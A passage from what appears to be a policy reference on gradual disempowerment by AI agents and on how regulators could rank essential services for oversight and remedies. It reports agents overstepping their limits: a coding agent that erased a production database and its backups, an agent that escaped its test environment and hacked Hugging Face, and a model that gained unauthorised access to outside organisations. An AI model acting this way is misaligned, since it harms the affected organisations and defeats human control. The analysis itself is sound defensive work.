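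The pessimistic argument is that governments listen to people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues stress the need for taxes, while Mowshowitz gives more weight to people's ability to strike or rebel. Oil-rich countries are the closest existing comparison. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, whereas Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A government that no longer depends on taxing wages can therefore stay democratic, though having strong institutions beforehand probably helps.

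*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that governments could weaken their institutions by devoting money and experts to visible crises, losing the ability to plan for slower problems, and then delegating more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. In Sahoo's simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. The simulated institutions are hypothetical, so these figures are weak evidence about timing.

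Jedlička (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that the mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe only reinforce the decline. In Jedlička's view, they say little about the people who would resist, and assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt. They also expect a fairly uniform result worldwide, although the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI and protect workers very differently.

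Jedlička's examples of resistance include the English Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, which sought limits on the use of AI. Professionals facing displacement by AI may also be better at organising than earlier workers were.

This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance has limits. The Luddites did not stop mechanisation. The screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts, and a strike loses its force once an employer can do without the strikers. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work early, while people still do much of the essential work.

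### Disempowerment without a central industry

Disempowerment of this kind does not require control of a central industry. In the example, automating 43% of the work in every industry lowers total wages to 65, the same total as automating all of Digital services. No industry becomes a more important supplier, and no agent needs to be able to stop anyone's production. Retail trade and health care provide few essential inputs to other industries, but they employ far more people than power stations do, so automating them could reduce people's economic role more than automating power stations would.

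Agents could also control a central industry while most people kept their jobs. Automating all of Energy would leave 95 of the 115 in wages, but whoever ran it could cut off power to the other two industries. Energy would therefore rank high by leverage but last by lost wages.

Central industries may matter more for whether people can reverse a loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses this reversibility to distinguish ordinary delegation from permanent disempowerment. Suppose a government responds to widespread job losses by taxing automated firms heavily. If people can still run the power grid, the payment system and the telephone network, the government can enforce the tax on firms that refuse to pay. If only agents can run them, and the government can neither direct nor replace those agents, it may be unable to collect the money. This example suggests that broad displacement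 would be much harder to undo after people had lost control of a few essential industries, though no study has tested the connection.

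## Choosing where oversight comes first

People are more likely to regain control of an essential service if someone has prepared for it, but regulators cannot prepare every industry at once, so they must choose where to start. Financial regulators already make a similar choice about ordinary suppliers. Banks came to rely on a few cloud companies well before they had AI agents, and regulators now have procedures for deciding which of those companies to oversee directly.

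### How governments pick out critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, lets regulators designate a technology supplier as critical. The criteria include the supplier's systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and the availability of alternatives, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Regulators begin with registers in which banks, insurers and other firms list their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) adds that the registers identify the suppliers behind each firm's critical functions, which is firm-level evidence that input-output tables lack.

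In November 2025 the regulators designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. On 2 December 2026 officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify later, but they set no timetable. Overseers can inspect a designated supplier, demand information, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report doubts in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* about how much control designation gives regulators over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

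Direct contracts can also hide a shared AI developer. Suppose three banks buy fraud detection from three software firms that all build on the same model. Each firm appears to have a third of the market, but all three depend on one developer. A register shows this only if it records the suppliers' own suppliers.

Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury can designate a service provider as a "critical third party" if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) gives two criteria: how much the services matter to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. Unlike DORA's criteria, these do not explicitly mention alternatives to the provider.

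The designations of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, the first four, took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of British organisations relied on these companies for their infrastructure (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026). In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Yet a survey by two of the regulators found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems, those that matter most to their business (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

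The British regime took a long time to start. A Bank of England committee began monitoring the risk in 2017, Parliament passed the law in 2023, and oversight began in 2026. The Treasury expects each further designation to take about six months. AI models change faster than that, so it helps that the Treasury designates companies instead of individual services.

The United States starts by identifying critical functions. In 2019 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a list of 55, such as distributing electricity and settling payments. In a 2024 memorandum, the president also directed CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure would have national effects. The list of these entities is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes AI developers. The policy was put under review by an executive order in March 2025.

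American officials study linkages, but not mainly through purchases. Energy Department staff use AI to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). For example, a water pump depends on electricity no matter how little the water company pays for it.

The US does not designate AI infrastructure as a critical sector. The advocacy group ARI (2026) examines it using CISA's four tests: whether the sector is coherent, whether its disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave a gap, and whether coordination would help. The third test is a useful addition to any ranking, because an industry that everyone depends on may already have good oversight.

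The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI systems according to their intended use. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that shuts valves at a gas company could qualify, but one that buys the company's gas probably would not, even though it might have more influence over other firms. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

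Separate rules in the Act apply to developers of general-purpose models, regardless of which industry uses the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other organisations, but that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

None of these regimes seems to use input-output linkages. DORA's registers and the American models come closest to measuring dependence. The European and British lists cover only suppliers to the financial sector, so a company whose agents ran every water utility in Europe could be on neither list.

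### Why infrastructure needs attention early

*Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues for looking beyond finance. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is becoming part of the core operations of American infrastructure faster than operators are learning to manage the risks. They write that a failed model at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility might cut off the power. The comparison somewhat understates the risk in finance, since a bank's payment system can fail too.

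Pendleton and colleagues also point out that the dependence is mutual. AI helps manage electricity grids and communications networks, and data centres need both to operate. This could make recovery harder than either industry has planned for. After a blackout, a grid operator might need its agents to restart the power stations while the data centre running those agents has no power. A recovery plan therefore has to work without the agents, at least until the data centre is running again.

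As AI displaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene. The study recommends applying established practices for managing risky technology before reversing course becomes too expensive. Utilities connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. That history supports acting early, but it does not show which utilities or agents to examine first.

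### A procedure for ranking

The following procedure is original to this reference. It ranks services, such as settling payments, because a whole industry usually combines urgent and postponable work. Five properties matter:

1. **Decision authority.** How much of the service could agents stop or redirect without a person's approval?
2. **Structural importance.** How much would customers lose each day if the service stopped?
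3. **Replaceability.** How long would customers go without it, after using up their stocks and before finding a substitute?
4. **Concentration of model supply.** What share of the agents could one company, government or fault stop together?
5. **Reversibility.** Would people be able to take over again, and would the damage end once they did?

The first four can go into a rough score:

loss = a × c × d × t,

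where a is the share of the service under agents' authority, c is the largest share of those agents that could stop together, d is customers' daily loss from a complete stop, and t is the number of days they go without. Multiplying makes sense because agents with no authority have nothing to withhold, and customers who can switch at once lose little.

Payments and film production show how the factors work. The figures are invented.

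| | Payments | Film production |
|---|---|---|
| Service under agents' authority (a) | 30% | 80% |
| Agents that could stop together (c) | 50% | 80% |
| Customers' loss per day (d) | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Time to replace the service | 4 days | 30 days |
| Time that stocks last | 1 day | 180 days |
| Days without it (t) | 3 | 0 |
| Loss | $900 million | 0 |

In this example, agents run a far larger share of film production than of payments, and one developer supplies most of the film agents. But cinemas and broadcasters have half a year of finished films in reserve, so a month's interruption would barely affect them. Even with no reserve, they would lose $192 million, about a fifth of the loss from an interruption to payments. If payments stopped, shops could use cash and credit for a day, but then many would have to turn customers away.

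Regulators should consider reversibility separately because some losses continue after the service returns. A hospital cannot undo a death, and a company may be unable to recover deleted records. Some services are also needed to restore others. Regulators should therefore move health care, electricity and telecommunications up the list even if their dollar scores are moderate.

The score measures damage to customers, not leverage. A controller can extract no more from a target than the target itself would lose, as the Change Healthcare ransom illustrated. Damage is still the better basis for public oversight, because the public bears it whether or not anyone makes a demand. For services with the highest scores, a regulator can also ask who would receive a threat and how much they would give up.

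The score is precise enough to sort services into broad groups, but not to rank them exactly. Nobody publishes reliable figures for a or c, and an estimate of either that is three times too high makes the score three times too high. An error that size would not put film production above payments, but it could easily reverse the order of telecommunications and electricity.

### What an index of linkages would get wrong

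Film production also shows how a regulator could waste effort by relying on linkages. A film shoot buys from carpenters, caterers, hotels and equipment firms, so film production could have a strong backward linkage. These suppliers would lose orders if filming stopped, but they could sell to others, and few businesses need a new film to operate. Payment services might buy less from other industries and still be far harder to do without.

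The same problem occurs in official tables. Hypothetical extraction ranked arts, entertainment and recreation far above utilities in Malta, and retail trade far above utilities in the United States. A regulator who followed those rankings would inspect casinos in Malta and shops in the United States before power companies.

Forward linkages are a better starting point, because they measure sales to other producers. But they might not change if a power company gave an agent control of its switches, because the company's purchases and sales could stay the same. They would also miss a firm such as Change Healthcare, whose sales were tiny compared with the health care that depended on it.

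Ratings of essential inputs and registers of contracts are better than input-output linkages for choosing which service to examine first. Linkages become more useful after a regulator has made that choice. They can help identify customers further down the supply chain that would pay more if an agent raised prices, or suppliers that would lose orders during a long interruption.

### What each remedy changes

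The payment example can also show how remedies differ. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Remedy | What changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $900 million |
| Second supplier | One party can stop 25% of the agents, down from 50% | $450 million |
| Retained staff | Service returns after 2 days, down from 4 | $300 million |
| Tested fallback | Shops can take payments offline for an extra day | $600 million |
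| Limits on authority | Agents can stop 10% of payments, down from 30% | $300 million |
| Reporting | Nothing directly | $900 million |

The sizes of these effects depend on the invented figures, but each remedy changes a different factor, so the remedies can reinforce one another. Retaining staff and limiting authority together would lower the loss to $100 million.

A second supplier helps only if it can keep working when the first one stops. Form3, which processes payments, runs its services across several cloud providers at once. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes a paper by techUK, a technology trade association, on how more competition and choice in AI and cloud computing could help British finance. Having two suppliers gives little protection if both use the same underlying model or are subject to the same government, as foreign customers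 learned when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

Retained staff need enough practice to do the work and enough capacity to handle the most urgent part of it. A payments company that could process only a tenth of its normal volume by hand might start with wages and pharmacy orders. It would have to agree on these priorities beforehand, because staff would have little time to negotiate during an interruption.

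**A tested fallback** might be an older program, a paper procedure or a way of working offline. Testing matters because a fallback can share a hidden dependence with the system it replaces. *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks* (Mills, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The backups would have protected the company from a broken disk, but the agent had permission to erase them. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that regulators are already asking banks about their recovery plans.

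In May 2026, CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance that is mainly about limiting agents' authority. It sorts the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. As Mills summarises it, companies should give each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and only the access its task requires. Agents and the services they use should verify each other's identity before communicating.

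Expiring credentials matter for reversibility because an operator can end an agent's access by not renewing them. The guidance also calls for continuous monitoring and for human approval of actions that affect financial systems, physical processes or sensitive data. Approval has to come before the action, because a person monitoring the agent could not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

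The guidance covers how a company should run its own agents, so it cannot address every industry-wide concern. For example, a hundred companies could all follow it perfectly and still depend on the same developer.

**Reporting** on agents' spending and decisions would supply the figures missing from the score, though it would not make an interruption less harmful. Companies could report how much money agents commit without a person checking, which deliveries or accounts they can block, how often people overrule them, and which developer's model they use. A regulator could then move on from a utility whose agents only answer customers' questions to one whose agents switch off supplies.

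### Limits for a whole market

Some risks remain even if every company limits its own agents sensibly. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that trading agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress" by all reacting alike. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she thinks new rules may be necessary.

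Limiting each agent's trades would not solve this problem, because a million small sales can move prices as much as one large one. Market-wide limits could solve it. American exchanges already pause trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, under rules that date to the 1987 crash. A narrower rule might slow only the agents' automatic sales, leaving other traders free to buy.

Kohli's simulation of AI-managed wealth gives some support for such limits. A set of measures that included a cap on trading under stress made market-wide falls smaller, while adding providers did not. The simulation does not isolate the cap's effect, and real investors might sell earlier if they feared that a cap would keep them from selling later. Still, the results suggest that a second supplier is the wrong remedy when the danger comes from many agents following similar rules.

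### How much diversification is enough

The score gives each percentage point of concentration equal weight, which is wrong when one supplier controls nearly all of the supply. In Clayton and colleagues' measure of power, cutting a supplier's share from 95% to 85% reduces its power far more than cutting it from 50% to 40%.

A regulator with limited money should look first for essential services with a single supplier. Helping one small rival enter such a market may do more good than dividing an already competitive market more evenly.

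That argument assumes the rival can expand and buyers have time to adjust. The production formula for the German gas shortage shows what happens if the rival cannot expand. The table shows how much output customers lose when their main supplier stops providing an input that makes up 1% of their costs.

| Share of supply that the second supplier keeps going | Loss at an elasticity of 0.5 | Loss at an elasticity of 0.1 |
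|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 8% | 83% |
| 20% | 4% | 67% |
| 50% | 1% | 18% |

If customers are moderately flexible about replacing an input, a second supplier with a tenth of the market prevents most of the damage. If they can hardly replace it, they still face an 83% loss with that second supplier, and increasing its share from 20% to 50% prevents much more damage than the first 20% did.

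Modest diversification is a good defence against a threat that unfolds over months, because customers have time to redesign their work and a small rival supplier has time to grow. It is much weaker against a sudden stop in supply. Plans for a payment system or a power grid therefore need to combine a small rival with spare capacity, retained staff and rules about which customers are served first.

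### What oversight costs, and who would pay

Requiring human approval for every action can be the most expensive remedy. If an agent made 10,000 decisions a day and each took three minutes to check, the checking would take 500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 60 people. If people checked only irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's records, the checking would take four hours. But somebody would first have to decide which actions are irreversible, and an agent could still cause serious harm through a series of small reversible ones.

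Retaining staff can benefit society more than it benefits the company, because some of the damage from an interruption falls on others. Suppose, as in the example, that keeping the staff costs a payments company $4 million a year and reduces the damage from an interruption by $600 million. Society gains if the yearly chance of such an interruption is above about 0.7%. If the company itself would save only $20 million, it gains only when the chance is above 20%. A well-run company could therefore reasonably dismiss staff whom society would benefit from keeping, which is the strongest argument for requiring it to keep them.

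Direct oversight also costs money. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers charged for oversight will probably pass some of the cost on to banks and their customers. Adding a second supplier means paying for capacity that mostly sits idle, and each additional connection gives attackers another way in.

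Oversight can increase concentration. A large developer can afford lawyers and inspections more easily than a new rival can. Customers may also take designation as a sign of quality, although the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation. The banks JP Morgan Chase and Charles Schwab began blocking unauthorised outside agents from customers' accounts in October 2026 while building their own agents. The blocks limit what outside agents can do, but they may also leave customers with only their bank's agent.

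### Whether industries are the right place to start

Critics could object that AI risk comes from what models can do, regardless of where companies use them. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A ranking based on where companies had given agents authority would have missed both cases, because nobody had given these agents authority over the organisations they entered.

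This is a good reason to test models for dangerous capabilities before release and to oversee their developers directly, but a weaker reason to ignore industries. A capable model would do more harm by breaking into a power company than a film studio, and the ranking helps decide which of them needs manual controls more. Those controls would help in a disruption caused by a hostile agent, a developer's threat or a storm.

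Real interruptions support the objection that particular companies matter more than industries, and the European and British regimes already designate companies. But a regulator cannot collect every contract in the economy. DORA could require detailed registers because it covers only finance. By starting with a few essential services, regulators would learn where to ask for similar registers next, and could then use those registers to choose which companies to inspect.

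The ranking would also need regular revision, because a service can move from the bottom to the top when its operator changes an agent's permissions, even if its sales, staff and place in the input-output table stay the same. Operators of the most important services could report such changes in advance, while people still know how to do the work.
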